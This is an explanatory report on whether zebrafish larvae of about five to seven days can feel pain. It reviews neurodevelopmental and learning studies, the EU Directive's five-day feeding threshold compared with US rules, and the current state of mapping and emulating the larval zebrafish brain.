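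The first is Dirian, Galant and colleagues (2014), *Spatial Regionalization and Heterochrony in the Formation of Adult Pallial Neural Stem Cells*. They bred fish in which a drug permanently turned certain stem cells red, gave the drug at different ages and looked at where the red cells were in the adult. The dorsomedial pallium, near the top and midline, came from stem cells already active at 2 dpf. The lateral pallium came from a small pool of cells that multiplied first and began making neurons only at 5 dpf.

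A larva of 5 to 7 dpf therefore has the working beginnings of a dorsomedial pallium but almost no lateral pallium. This supports NIH's position only if pain depends on the lateral part. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because many anatomists compare the dorsomedial part with the mammalian amygdala, which is involved in fear, and the lateral part with the hippocampus, which is involved in memory.

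Dirian and colleagues did not find a sudden change at the end of the first week either. Cells that carried the marker at 3.5 dpf later formed 33% of the stem-cell layer in the adult pallium, and cells that carried it at 15 dpf formed 85%. Furlan, Cuccioli and colleagues (2017), in *Life-Long Neurogenic Activity of Individual Neural Stem Cells*, found that the pallium grows throughout the fish's life as individual stem cells keep producing neurons. The pallium is unfinished at 7 dpf in the sense that it is still growing, which is also true at a year.

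NIH also cites a 2018 paper in which Lal and colleagues identified forebrain neurons that zebrafish need for fear conditioning, which is learning that a signal predicts something bad. If a young larva lacked these neurons, it could not learn this connection, but it might still find the bad event unpleasant. Goldfish without a forebrain still flee a shock.

### Learning in the first ten days

The most relevant paper NIH cites is *Ontogeny of Classical and Operant Learning Behaviors in Zebrafish* (Valente, Huang and colleagues, 2012). The researchers displayed a different pattern under each half of a tank and gave the fish a small shock whenever it swam over one of them. After half an hour they turned off the shocks and watched which half the fish avoided. Zebrafish learned this reliably from the third week and almost perfectly by the sixth. In a second version, the shock came with the pattern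 wherever the fish was, and learning became reliable only in the fourth week.

The youngest fish Valente and colleagues tested were 7 dpf, so their work covers only the end of the period NIH describes. They warn that results before the third week varied widely and that some younger larvae may have learned. In the second version, they trained fish repeatedly in groups, and they say the repeated unshocked trials and interference between fish may have hidden earlier learning.

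The larger problem is that NIH uses an experiment on learning as evidence about feeling. Learning doesn't prove that an animal feels, and an animal that feels pain may still fail to learn from it. A person with severe amnesia, for example, may learn nothing from an injury that hurt badly. To avoid the shocks, a larva had to see the pattern, connect it with the shock and remember the connection. A larva that failed at any of these steps would produce the same result as one that didn't mind the shock.

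Younger larvae can learn when the task suits them. A 2023 review, *Learning and memory formation in zebrafish*, describes larvae of 6 to 8 dpf that learned to prefer a particular place, and partly immobilized larvae of 8 dpf that learned to switch off unpleasant heat by moving their tails. As the latter learned, the connections between activity in the cerebellum and in the habenula changed in ways that tracked the larva's choices. So the habenula takes part in decisions about an unpleasant stimulus within a day of the age at which NIH says the circuitry is absent.

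Mark Aizenberg and Erin Schuman, at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, paired a light with a touch until larvae responded to the light, according to the institute's summary. In *Learning and visual discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish* (2022), biologists put food near one of two patterns twice a day from 8 to 12 days after fertilization. The larvae came to spend more time near that pattern, and could also tell a figure from its mirror image.

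*Visual Contrast Modulates Operant Learning Responses in Larval Zebrafish* (2019) describes a modified version of Valente's task in which contrast affected how larvae responded, so some of the earlier failures may have happened because larvae couldn't see the stimuli well.

Larval behaviour in the first week also goes beyond reflexes. *Learning steers the ontogeny of an efficient hunting sequence in zebrafish larvae* (2020) shows that larvae that had hunted live prey caught it more successfully afterwards, and concludes that early learning may be limited to particular tasks. That seems the best reading of the results as a whole. NIH's 2009 picture of a purely reflexive larva therefore seems too simple, but the results don't show that the larva feels anything.

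Lopez-Luna and colleagues' results also count against the claim that fright comes later. After ten minutes in alarm substance, an extract of damaged skin, larvae at 5 dpf were much less active (U = 1, the strongest difference in the paper), and the anti-anxiety drug diazepam prevented the change. However, Lopez-Luna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the larvae recognised the substance as a warning. It might have slowed them for other reasons.

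### What it means for a larva to "lose consciousness"

In *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of electrical stunning on zebrafish larvae*, Burkhardt, Leyden and colleagues (2025) report that larvae four days post-fertilization "lose consciousness" in less than a second when an electric field passes through their water. The phrase seems to imply that the larvae were conscious beforehand.

Burkhardt and colleagues looked for a kinder way to kill larvae after experiments. The standard anaesthetic takes about 15 seconds to make a larva lose its balance, and chilled larvae can survive for hours. An alternating electric field of 50 volts per centimetre killed every larva they tested when applied for 32 seconds. They also wanted to know how soon the larvae stopped being able to suffer.

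They relied on three signs. The larvae rolled over after 0.89 seconds on average. Afterwards, they didn't startle when poked with a blunt needle. And in seven larvae under a microscope, the optic tectum stopped responding to a light that went on and off every six seconds. Before the shock, 3.5% of the 4,958 neurons measured followed the light, and afterwards none of 3,369 did. Slow waves of activity crossed the brain instead, until all signals stopped.

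Only the rolling over was shown to happen within a second. The poke came after the current was off, and the six-second light cycle was too slow to show whether the larvae lost their vision in the first second. The current also drove the tail muscles directly, at exactly 60 beats per second, so a larva might have rolled over because its muscles had seized, while it still felt whatever it could feel.

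Burkhardt and colleagues follow a convention in anaesthesia research that an animal is probably unconscious once it can no longer right itself. The convention is reasonable for an adult rat because most people accept that the rat was conscious beforehand. Whether a larva is conscious at 4 days post-fertilisation is disputed, so "lose consciousness" means only that the larva stopped righting itself and stopped responding to touch and light. Burkhardt and colleagues say the extent to which fish suffer from pain is still an open question. Their method makes sense as a precaution in case larvae suffer.

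### Applying each test to the larva

Key's test most clearly implies that larvae feel no pain. If adult fish lack the circuits that pain requires, larvae lack them too, because their pallium is smaller and less developed. Rose would agree, since he already rejects adult behaviour as evidence of pain, and larval behaviour is less impressive.

The larva partly meets the 2014 criteria for animal pain that Sneddon helped to write. It has nociceptors, and their signals reach the hypothalamus. Opioids restore its normal swimming after a shock, though the acid results are too unreliable to add much. The evidence on motivation is thin at 5 dpf and better by 8 dpf, when larvae learn to turn off heat. No larval study matches those in which goldfish weighed hunger against shocks or adult zebrafish moved to a bare chamber for a painkiller. The painkiller experiment may be possible with younger fish,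 since larvae of 6 to 8 dpf can learn to prefer a place. On these criteria, pain in a larva of 5 to 7 dpf is plausible but much less well supported than in an adult.

Mason and Lavery would say that nobody has shown that zebrafish feel pain at five to seven days. Severed spinal cords and plants can match the larva's responses to acid and lidocaine, and Mason and Lavery don't accept simple conditioning as evidence. The larvae that moved their tails to escape heat come closest to meeting the standard, but they were adjusting a movement they already make, and a rat with a severed spinal cord can do that too. Mason and Lavery prefer tests in which animals use levers to report what they feel, but a fish that struggles to learn which half of a tank gives shocks probably couldn't learn to do this. They would treat a negative result at this age as weak evidence against pain, and they would protect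 the larva anyway.

Merker's view is the most favourable to feeling in a larva, because he places basic experience in the midbrain, which develops early. Zebrafish follow moving scenes with their eyes by 4 dpf, and at that age Burkhardt and colleagues found that separate groups of tectal neurons respond to light going on and to light going off. These responses don't show that the tectum combines the surroundings, the body's needs and the possible actions into one scene. But a larva that hunts has to do something like this, so if Merker is right, a larva of 5 to 7 dpf probably has some experience, and the immature pallium that NIH stresses would matter little.

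A larva of 5 to 7 dpf is at least an investigation priority in Birch's terms. It also seems to qualify as a sentience candidate, since his case for adult fish rests largely on the midbrain and the larva has a working tectum. Splitting belief equally among his five positions gave adult fish a 40 to 60% chance of being sentient. Discounting the two midbrain positions by a fifth because the larva is immature, and giving the third position between none and half of its weight, gives the larva a chance of about 32 to 42%. These discounts are guesses, but the larva's chance would be far below the adult's only if the midbrain positions needed a much larger discount than its early development suggests.

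## The European rule that protects zebrafish from about five days

Lawmakers who regulate animal experiments have to decide when in its development a fish becomes protected, even though nobody knows when a zebrafish begins to feel pain, or whether it ever does. For most European laboratories, the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets that point, and member states must write it into their own law. The directive covers live vertebrates other than humans, including "independently feeding larval forms", as well as cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and mammals in the last third of their development before birth.

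An experiment on a protected animal counts as a "procedure" if it might hurt the animal at least as much as a skilled needle insertion. The experimenter then needs an authorised project, must use as few animals as possible and must normally give an anaesthetic. In all but exceptional cases, the law forbids procedures that cause severe, long-lasting pain that nobody can relieve. With one exception, none of these rules apply to experiments on zebrafish larvae that cannot yet feed.

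The exception, in Article 1(4), covers younger animals that will live past the threshold and are likely to suffer then as a result of the experiment. If a biologist alters a gene in a newly fertilised egg so that the fish will develop a painful disease at three weeks, the Directive covers that egg from the start. It does not cover a three-day-old larva that someone puts in a caustic solution and kills the next day, because the larva never reaches the protected stage. Article 1(4) therefore does not address anything the larva feels before it can feed.

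### Where the number five comes from

The Directive gives no age in days. The five-day figure appears in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020), which sets out how governments compile their yearly statistics on animal experiments. Fish are counted once "the gut is open end to end and the fish would normally take food". According to the decision, this age differs between species and often depends on water temperature. Zebrafish kept at about 28 °C "shall be reported 5 days post fertilisation".

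The five-day rule sets when laboratories must start counting zebrafish in their reports. A court deciding whether a particular larva was protected would start from the words "independently feeding". Norecopa's *Legislation on fish research*, a guide from Norway's platform for reducing and improving animal experiments, describes five days as a common convention and says that neither European nor Norwegian law or guidance defines the age more exactly. The guide is right about protection but overlooks the counting rule. The distinction seldom matters in practice, since a laboratory that must report a fish from day five has little reason to treat it as unprotected at that age.

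The fullest scientific argument for the five-day figure came before the counting rule. Uwe Strähle, a zebrafish geneticist, and his co-authors made it in *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments*, a review published in 2011, the year after the Directive. National and regional authorities were then interpreting "independent feeding" in very different ways. Some laboratory tests needed larvae up to 120 hours after fertilisation, so Strähle and his co-authors asked whether a larva of that age could still count as unprotected.

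Strähle and colleagues decided against counting a larva's age from hatching, because hatching time varies with the strain of fish, the crowding of the eggs and the temperature, and a single batch hatches over a long period. They counted from fertilisation and looked at several signs of feeding: how far the gut and swim bladder had developed, whether the larva swallowed food, how well it swam and how much yolk it had left. By 120 hours after fertilisation, the yolk is running out, the larvae swim more, and most of them can hunt for the first time. They concluded that the law should apply from that point.

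They had an interest in the answer, because they worked with zebrafish and a line at 120 hours left the tests they were concerned about unregulated until the end. But the biology supports them reasonably well. Some larvae have no working gut until six days after fertilization, so a review written only to suit laboratories could have argued for a line at six days.

The bigger weakness is that Strähle and colleagues chose the age at which *most* larvae can hunt. If some can hunt at four and a half days, those fish meet the Directive's description half a day before anyone treats them as protected. A cautious rule would start with the earliest feeders, probably at four days, but Strähle and colleagues were asking only when a typical larva feeds.

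Strähle and colleagues trace the feeding criterion to an earlier opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the Commission, on when young animals used in experiments are at risk of poor welfare. By their summary, EFSA put the start of that risk in mammals at the last third of development inside the mother. For fish, it chose the stage at which the animal can feed itself and no longer depends on its yolk.

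The Directive follows the same pattern, but its preamble cites evidence for only part of it. Recital 8 cites scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain and suffering, and recital 9 cites evidence of an increased risk of pain in mammal fetuses late in gestation. No recital cites evidence that fish larvae start to suffer when they start to feed, or that they do not suffer earlier.

### How firm five days is

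Temperature is the most obvious reason the five-day count can vary, because fish are cold-blooded and develop more slowly in cooler water. The count holds only for fish at about 28 °C. The European Commission's advisory committee on health and environmental risks, SCHEER (2023), recommended keeping zebrafish at 24 to 29 °C, with 28 °C as the optimum. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024) made that range a legal requirement, which governments must apply from 4 December 2026.

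If larvae in a cooler tank develop a fifth more slowly, they need six and a quarter days to reach the stage that warmer larvae reach in five. The laboratory could then reasonably start protecting them at six days, and the Commission's rule would not clearly forbid this, because it leaves the choice of temperature to the staff responsible for the fish. The later start would not necessarily be worse for the larvae, since their brains have probably matured more slowly too. Feeding is a better marker than age in this respect.

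The words "independently feeding" are also ambiguous. They could describe a larva that can eat, one that is eating, or one that has to eat. A zebrafish can eat at about five days but can wait until 8 dpf without harm, as Hernandez and colleagues found in 2018. If the law protected only fish that had begun to eat, a laboratory could postpone protection for three days by withholding food.

The European Commission's counting rule refers to fish that "would normally take food", so a seven-day-old larva counts even if it has not been fed. This matters for neuroscience because the larvae in whole-brain experiments may never have eaten.

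The resulting numbers are approximate. The Commission lets laboratories estimate their totals for small fish because a dish can hold hundreds of larvae a few millimetres long.

### Britain and the United States

In 2011, before the Directive took effect in Britain, British law already used the same criterion, protecting fish and amphibians from the time they could feed independently, according to Strähle and colleagues. British laboratories also apply it to zebrafish at 5 dpf. Britain's departure from the European Union has therefore not changed a larva's legal position.

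American institutions generally count a zebrafish as a live vertebrate from hatching, at about 72 hours, about two days before the European rule applies. Earlier oversight does not necessarily mean stricter rules on how the animal is treated. NIH lets laboratories kill a six-day-old larva with bleach even though it is covered by this oversight, a method that would be cruel if the larva could feel pain.

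European rules on killing are more cautious at the same age. Valentim, van Eeden, Strähle and colleagues argued in *Euthanizing zebrafish legally in Europe* (2016) that the list of approved methods was too short for zebrafish. The Commission's 2024 changes added rapid chilling in water at 4 °C or below, but only for fish of at least 16 dpf, the age from which SCHEER had judged it reliable. Between 5 and 16 dpf, laboratories must therefore use another approved method, such as an anaesthetic overdose, unless they obtain an exemption for a method shown to be at least as humane.

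During the week of life when neuroscientists do most of their whole-brain work on zebrafish, the European rules take effect later than the American ones but require more. Which system protects larvae better depends on whether a fish can suffer on its fourth day, when only the American rules apply, and on how much the European rules reduce suffering after the fifth.

### The proposal to start at 72 hours

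A European Commission discussion paper suggested changing the Directive's annexes so that zebrafish would count as independently feeding from 72 hours after fertilisation, the line used in the United States. EARA, which lobbies for animal research in Europe, reported in May 2022 that the Commission had dropped the idea.

EARA and one of its members, the European Zebrafish Society, had sent the Commission a briefing that called the scientific assumptions behind the proposal "factually incorrect". According to EARA, the Commission accepted this and kept the 120-hour guideline. EARA's director, Kirk Leech, cited the outcome as proof that regulators listen to compelling scientific arguments. But EARA had opposed the change, and the Commission may have had other reasons for dropping it, such as the cost to governments of inspecting and recording far more animals. EARA estimated that the change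 would have brought millions more larvae under regulation.

The objectors were almost certainly right that a 72-hour-old zebrafish, which still lives on its yolk, is not feeding independently. But their objection concerns only what "feeding" means. It does not settle whether a three-day-old larva can suffer, which is the reason for having a threshold.

The Commission may have chosen this awkward route because it had no better one. The Directive's recitals list what the Commission may change by itself, such as standards of care and methods of killing. The phrase "independently feeding larval forms" is in Article 1, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend. To cover hatchlings without an amendment, the Commission had to claim that they feed.

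National governments have little room to act alone. Article 2 lets countries keep stricter rules that were in force on 9 November 2010 but does not provide for new ones. When the Commission revised the annexes in 2024, it set requirements for zebrafish water, lighting and crowding but did not change the age at which protection begins.

The rule also affects how common zebrafish appear to be in research, because official totals leave out every larva that dies before its fifth day. A 72-hour threshold would have raised those totals even if researchers had used the same number of fish. In its 2022 statement, EARA called zebrafish the second most used vertebrate in academic research, after mice. Elsewhere, EARA ranks them seventh among animals used in science in the European Union and Norway in 2022. Both rankings can be true because they cover different kinds of research.

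### Whether feeding marks the capacity to suffer

There is a good case for using feeding as a marker, because a larva has much less to decide while it lies on the bottom digesting yolk than when it hunts. To hunt, it must find moving prey, judge its distance, turn towards it and strike, which is close to the job Merker assigns to the midbrain.

Pain would also be more useful to a fish that can act on it. Larvae start swimming and feeding at about the same time because both need an inflated swim bladder and a coordinated body. Before then, a hatchling can dart away from a touch, which takes only a reflex, but it cannot search for a better place. If pain evolved because it teaches animals what to avoid, one might expect it to appear at about the age when a fish starts to move around and make choices.

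Feeding is also a practical test. An inspector can check whether a fish's gut is open and whether it takes food, but nobody can check whether it feels anything. The same test works for sea bass, salmon and medaka without separate research on each. A law needs a line that people can apply in routine work, so feeding is better than a more meaningful line that nobody could locate.

The argument against the five-day threshold is that nothing known about the larva's nervous system changes abruptly when the gut opens. The tectum already responds to light four days after fertilisation. The lateral pallium begins to make neurons on day five, but it has no established role in pain. If a larva has some chance of suffering at five days, its chance at four days is only slightly smaller.

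Other species show more clearly that the feeding test sorts animals largely by how much food their mothers put in the egg, which has no obvious connection with what they can feel. A newly hatched salmon lives on a large yolk for several weeks, so it can be much older than a five-day zebrafish and have a larger brain, yet still lack protection because it has not begun to eat. Young octopuses and squid feed as soon as they hatch, so the European Commission counts them as protected from hatching.

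The European Union's rule for mammals also undermines the test. A mouse foetus gets all its food from its mother, yet the Directive protects it in the last third of gestation because of evidence that it may feel pain. The Directive therefore doesn't treat dependence on the mother for food as proof that an animal cannot suffer. Lawmakers could defend a different criterion for fish as the best available substitute for missing evidence, but the Directive never describes it as one.

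The most serious objection to the threshold is that laboratories respond by replacing protected fish with unprotected larvae. Article 4(1) requires experimenters to use a method without live animals wherever a satisfactory one exists. Because larvae below the threshold fall outside the law, scientists treat tests on them as a method without live animals. The title of Strähle's review calls zebrafish embryos an "alternative to animal experiments", and Lopez-Luna and colleagues recommended unprotected larvae as replacements for adults in pain research. A biologist who moves a painful test from adult fish to four-day-old larvae therefore reduces the number of animals counted in the official figures.

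Replacing adult fish with larvae this young reduces suffering only if the larvae suffer much less than adults, because experimenters use far more of them. Lopez-Luna and colleagues used ten times as many larvae for each treatment as Sneddon used trout in her whole morphine experiment. Rough estimates for slightly older larvae suggest that a four-day-old larva is more than half as likely to be sentient as an adult. If so, replacing one adult with two larvae increases the expected number of sentient animals in the experiment. A larva's pain might be far milder or briefer than an adult's, which would change this calculation, but nobody has measured either.

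The arguments support feeding as a sensible point for regulators to start requiring paperwork, but they give little reason to think a larva cannot suffer the day before it starts to feed. This fits well with Birch's test of proportion, since a laboratory could give four-day-old larvae a quick death and some pain relief with little effort or expense, even if licensing every experiment on them would be a greater burden than the risk justified.

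### What the rule covers when a laboratory copies a brain

Emulating a larval zebrafish will usually require a real one first, and European law applies to that fish if it is at least about five days old. The law's requirements depend on what the laboratory does to the fish.

If the laboratory only kills the fish and slices its brain to map the wiring, the work is not a procedure under the Directive, because Article 3 excludes killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues. The Directive still requires a competent person to kill the fish with as little pain as possible. Under the European Commission's reporting rules, governments normally include such fish only in a report they file every five years, not in the annual statistics.

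If the laboratory records the brain's activity first, the larva has to stay awake and still under a microscope, perhaps for hours. The authority that licenses the work has to judge whether that is worse than a needle. An experiment that adds heat or electric shocks, to capture how the brain responds to injury, would be much more likely to pass that threshold. Anaesthetic would suppress the activity the experimenter wants to record, and Article 14 allows an exception in such cases. The same article also forbids giving an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless the animal has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief, which affects any laboratory that paralyses larvae to keep them still.

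The fish must also carry the protein that makes active neurons glow. Creating a new genetically modified line can itself count as a procedure if it may harm the fish. Once staff have assessed an established line and found it healthy, the European Commission no longer requires them to report its breeding.

The Directive does not cover the emulation, because Article 1 applies only to live animals and a program is not one, however closely it reproduces a fish. An experimenter who wanted to burn a living six-day-old larva would have to justify the harm, keep the number of animals down and respect a limit on reusing an animal that had already suffered. The Directive would not prevent the same person from applying that burn to the emulation ten thousand times, or require them to tell anyone.

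European law encourages researchers to replace animals with computer models. Recital 10 sets the full replacement of live animals as the final goal, and the European Commission's form for describing a project gives computer modelling as an example of how to use fewer of them. A form completed after the project ends includes a question on whether it has led to new computer-based methods that could replace animals. This is good policy for nearly every model in use, since few people would think a statistical model of drug doses could feel pain. But if an accurate emulation of a fish could feel pain, the same policy would move suffering from regulated animals to unregulated emulations.

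If a laboratory recorded a four-day-old larva, killed it before it was five days old and built the emulation from its brain, European law on animal experiments would cover neither the larva nor the emulation.

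## How much of the larval zebrafish brain has been mapped and modelled

Nobody had emulated a larval zebrafish by October 2026, and no existing model comes close. The mapping is much further along than the modelling. Researchers have imaged several whole larval brains, and in at least one case they had first recorded that brain's activity. Software has traced the wiring roughly, and people are correcting the tracing by hand. The models built so far either use the real wiring of a few thousand neurons or predict the activity of many neurons without using wiring data.

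### Maps of a six-day and a seven-day brain

Harvard and Google made the Fish1 map from a zebrafish 7 days after fertilisation. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, describe 370 terabytes of electron microscope images covering the brain and the front of the spinal cord. They found 187,053 cell bodies and counted at least 116,000 as neurons because software detected synapses on them. The rest include glia, which are non-neuronal brain cells, and neurons whose branches the software failed to attach.

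A neuron usually sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. The software found 29.5 million synapses between axons and dendrites, and Petkova and colleagues estimate that 15% of these are false detections. They had bred the fish so that its main excitatory neurons glowed in one colour and its main inhibitory neurons in another, and they photographed it alive before slicing it, which let them label about 41,000 neurons by type. They did not record the fish's brain activity.

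Fish1 is not yet a usable wiring diagram of the whole brain. The software joined only about a fifth of the brain's nerve fibres, by length, to a cell body, and most of the joined pieces are dendrites. In an average region, the map links the receiving side of just over 30% of synapses to a particular cell body, but the sending side of fewer than 2%, so for most synapses it doesn't show which neuron the signal comes from.

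People can join the pieces by hand in an online tool that Harvard University has opened to other researchers. Petkova and colleagues had corrected about 1,500 cells, taking ten minutes to an hour on each. At that speed, correcting all 116,000 neurons would take one person 11 to 64 years of full-time work.

Fish Fire&Wire is a joint project of Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page, the team recorded a larval zebrafish's brain activity during a set of behaviours and then mapped the same brain. The fish was imaged six days after fertilisation and had about 140,000 neurons. The images also include glia, blood vessels, and sensory and motor organs outside the brain. Janelia expects correcting the map to take about 35 person-years.

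Janelia promised a fairly complete "snapshot" of the draft by the end of July 2026, and some version did come out. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), published on 3 September, reported that their team had released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from one larval zebrafish, and included an image from Fish Fire&Wire. It didn't give the release date or say how complete the dataset was, and it described the fully corrected map as still to come. Laboratories that get early access must agree not to submit papers using the data before 1 December 2027, so a whole-brain model based on this fish is unlikely to appear in print before 2028 unless the team publishes one itself.

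The fish is almost certainly the one whose recording Google turned into a public forecasting test, *ZAPBench* (2025). Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski wrote in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (February 2026) that the connectome of the ZAPBench fish was about to be released, and the two projects share researchers and many tasks. ZAPBench covers just over 70,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues took this to be 70 to 80% of the brain, but if this brain has 140,000 neurons, it is about half. A model that met their 90% threshold for a "whole brain" would then have to infer the activity of more than 50,000 neurons from their wiring alone.

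A modeller who combined Fish1's chemical labels with Fish Fire&Wire's activity would be using data from two fish a day apart in age, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a larva's brain changes substantially over days or even hours. Harvard, with laboratories in Paris and Konstanz, has also released a smaller dataset, Fish1.5, which has activity and wiring from one 7 dpf fish but covers only the part of the brain from the middle of the tectum to the front of the hindbrain.

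Both whole-brain maps come from fish past the European Union's five-day threshold but no older than seven days, an age at which NIH says larvae cannot yet feel pain. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra-regions*, a 2026 conference abstract on early findings from the maps, reports loops connecting the pallium with the preglomerular complex, a cell group that relays sensory signals to it. The abstract suggests that these loops might correspond to those between the thalamus and cortex in mammals. Because the loops seem to exist within the first week, they count somewhat against NIH's claim and against Key's claim that fish lack the long-range feedback connections that pain requires. But the evidence is a single abstract, its comparison with mammals is tentative, and loops alone do not show that fish have the layers, columns and repeated small circuits that Key also lists.

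Petkova and colleagues also traced the connections of a midbrain cell group that they compare to the mammalian periaqueductal grey, a region that helps organise defensive behaviour and can dampen pain. The larval group sends fibres a long way, and in earlier models it had a role in arousal, movement and the body's response to threat. It gives biologists a specific place to look when testing how a larva responds to injury, though its presence does not show that the larva feels anything.

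### From a living fish to a wiring diagram

For the ZAPBench recording, the experimenters held the fish's head still in gel and showed it moving patterns. Electrodes on the nerves that drive its tail let a computer detect when the fish tried to swim and move the patterns in response. The experimenters recorded its brain activity by calcium imaging. A thin sheet of laser light lit up one layer of the brain at a time while a camera photographed it. They took about one full picture a second, each made up of 72 layers, for two hours.

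The tasks included drifting stripes, random dots, flashes of light and darkness, and uneven lighting. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) adds "futility-induced passivity", in which a fish stops trying to swim because swimming doesn't move it forward.

Next, the researchers killed the fish, fixed its brain, stained it with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and set it in resin. For Fish1, they cut the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick and photographed each slice at 4 nanometres per pixel. Software then stitched the photographs together and lined up the slices.

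To trace a neuron, Google's software starts from a single pixel and works outwards, adding neighbouring pixels that it classifies as part of the same cell. It then joins the resulting pieces where it finds a high-confidence match. Petkova and colleagues report that the software almost never merged two different cells in the brain but left most neurons in fragments. Fragments are the preferable error because proofreaders can join them more easily than they can spot two cells merged into one. Other software marks the synapses.

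The last step matches each cell in the electron microscope images to the same cell in the living fish. This is difficult because fixing, staining and slicing distort the tissue. For Fish1, the researchers lined up the two sets of images by blood vessels and neurons with unusual shapes. They then reduced each set to a cloud of points, one per cell, and matched the clouds until they had 9,421 confidently matched cells to use as landmarks. People then checked 70,000 overlaid images of cells within 10 micrometres of a landmark. About 30% of the neurons with colour labels were too far from any landmark to match.

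The Fish Fire&Wire team also had to match recorded activity to the wiring, and Chen reports a match for a majority of the brain's neurons. A wrong match matters more than a missing one. If the software assigns one neuron's activity to its neighbour, a modeller will fit that activity to the wrong wiring, and the result may still look plausible.

### The models so far

Zanichelli and colleagues compare models on seven features to distinguish emulations, which reproduce the causes of a brain's activity, from simulations, which reproduce only the outputs. The features are the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the detail within each neuron, the size of the time steps, plasticity (lasting change in connections) and neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond). A model at the emulation end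 of the scale has a complete, checked connectome, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and several interacting neuromodulators.

The model that follows a fish's wiring most closely concerns eye position. When a fish looks to one side, a brief burst of signals moves its eyes, and neurons in its hindbrain must then keep firing to hold them in place. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 of the neurons involved and 75,000 synapses between them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the mapped piece is about 2.4% of the brain's volume, but the brain size they give elsewhere would make it 3%.

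In the model, the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is the share of *i*'s incoming synapses that come from *j*. Earlier studies of the circuit's chemistry helped the researchers decide which connections excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how widely the neurons in each group vary in their response to eye position, as recorded in 20 other larvae. This is good evidence that wiring from one fish can predict activity in others, at least for a simple circuit and for groups of neurons rather than individual ones.

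Liu and colleagues gave their simulated larva, simZFish, a body with seven segments that move through simulated water and two cameras for eyes. The model reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims along with its moving surroundings to hold its place in a current. The team based the circuit on recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and on the behaviour of 38 fish. They also put the circuit in a robot, which held its position in flowing water by sight alone.

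simZFish is a simulation of this response by the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, although Lueckmann and colleagues call it an emulation. The central part of its circuit has 36 units, each representing a group of similar neurons, and the designers inferred the connections from recordings instead of tracing them.

Forecasting models cover far more neurons. In ZAPBench, a program receives recorded brain activity and predicts what comes next, and its score is the average gap between its prediction and the recording. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) describes a program that predicts directly from video of the brain instead of from a separate activity trace for each neuron. It predicted better than the trace-based programs when given a short recording, and about as well when given a longer one. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did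 not improve its predictions.

Accurate predictions of brain activity don't show that a program works as the brain does. Lueckmann and colleagues demonstrated this with simZFish, which they used in place of a real fish because they knew exactly how it worked. They describe its activity by the rule a(t) = f(a(t−1), x(t)), where a is the activity of the 36 units and x is what the fish sees and whether it is swimming. Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition of emulation depends on matching this kind of rule. Lueckmann's team used a search guided by a language model to write hundreds of programs that predict the activity, and the best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods.

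This program did much worse on a pattern of motion not used in training. It also included connections among one group of units that have none in simZFish. The researchers then repeated the search and supplied a list of which connections exist, without their strengths. The best program from this second search did well on the new pattern and recovered which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in connection strength was less than a thirtieth of the first program's.

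The experiment also suggests that ranking models only by how well they continue a recording could put a correct model below a crude one. Without information about what the fish saw, even the true circuit predicted activity less accurately than a program that assumed activity would stay the same.

The result suggests that a wiring diagram plus a recording might be enough to recover connection strengths, which is encouraging for the connectome projects. But simZFish was an easy case, because the researchers could record every unit, without noise, a thousand times a second. In the real fish they can record perhaps half the neurons once a second, and they can't tell what the fish is smelling or feeling on its skin.

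Newer models are no closer to emulation. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) combines recordings from different individuals, including larval zebrafish, into one statistical model. Li, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neuro-computing*, built a network based on the tectum and its connections, without trying to reproduce the fish. They trained it to predict a set of equations used to study chaos, then used what they learned to design image-recognition software.

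| Model | What it covers | Where the wiring comes from | What it predicts or reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-position circuit | About 3,000 neurons | Electron microscope map of one fish | How groups of neurons respond to eye position |
| simZFish | 36 central units and a body | Inferred from recordings and behaviour | Swimming and turning in response to motion |
| Forecasting from video | Nearly the whole brain | None | The next moments of brain activity |
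| Tectum network of Li and colleagues | 52 categories of cell | Estimated chances of connection | Equations unrelated to fish |

Only the model of the eye-position circuit approaches emulation, because its activity follows from wiring traced in a real animal. It still falls well short on the other features, since its neurons are very simple and it covers only a small share of the brain. None of the four models includes neuromodulators or connections that change with experience.

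A lack of computing power is not holding the field back. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one graphics processor can run a simplified model of an insect's entire nervous system, which has about as many neurons as a larval zebrafish. Once a good model of the larva exists, running many copies of it should take little computing power.

### What is missing that matters for pain

The recordings contain no examples of injury, since the tasks Chen lists are all visual and none involves heat, acid or electric shock. A model fitted to these recordings would have to predict the response to a burn from the wiring and from how the fish reacts to stripes and flashes. The program that failed on an unfamiliar pattern of motion suggests that this prediction could be badly wrong. Modellers could fix the problem by recording a larva's brain while hurting it, which is the kind of experiment a good emulation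 might otherwise replace.

Chemical signals are probably the largest gap. Much of the evidence on pain in fish depends on peptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release. They include the body's own opioids and the oxytocin involved in the larva's response to irritants. Biologists have identified more than 100 neuropeptides in the zebrafish brain. They have sensors that work in zebrafish for six other signalling chemicals, including dopamine and noradrenaline, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe building sensors for the peptides as a remaining challenge.

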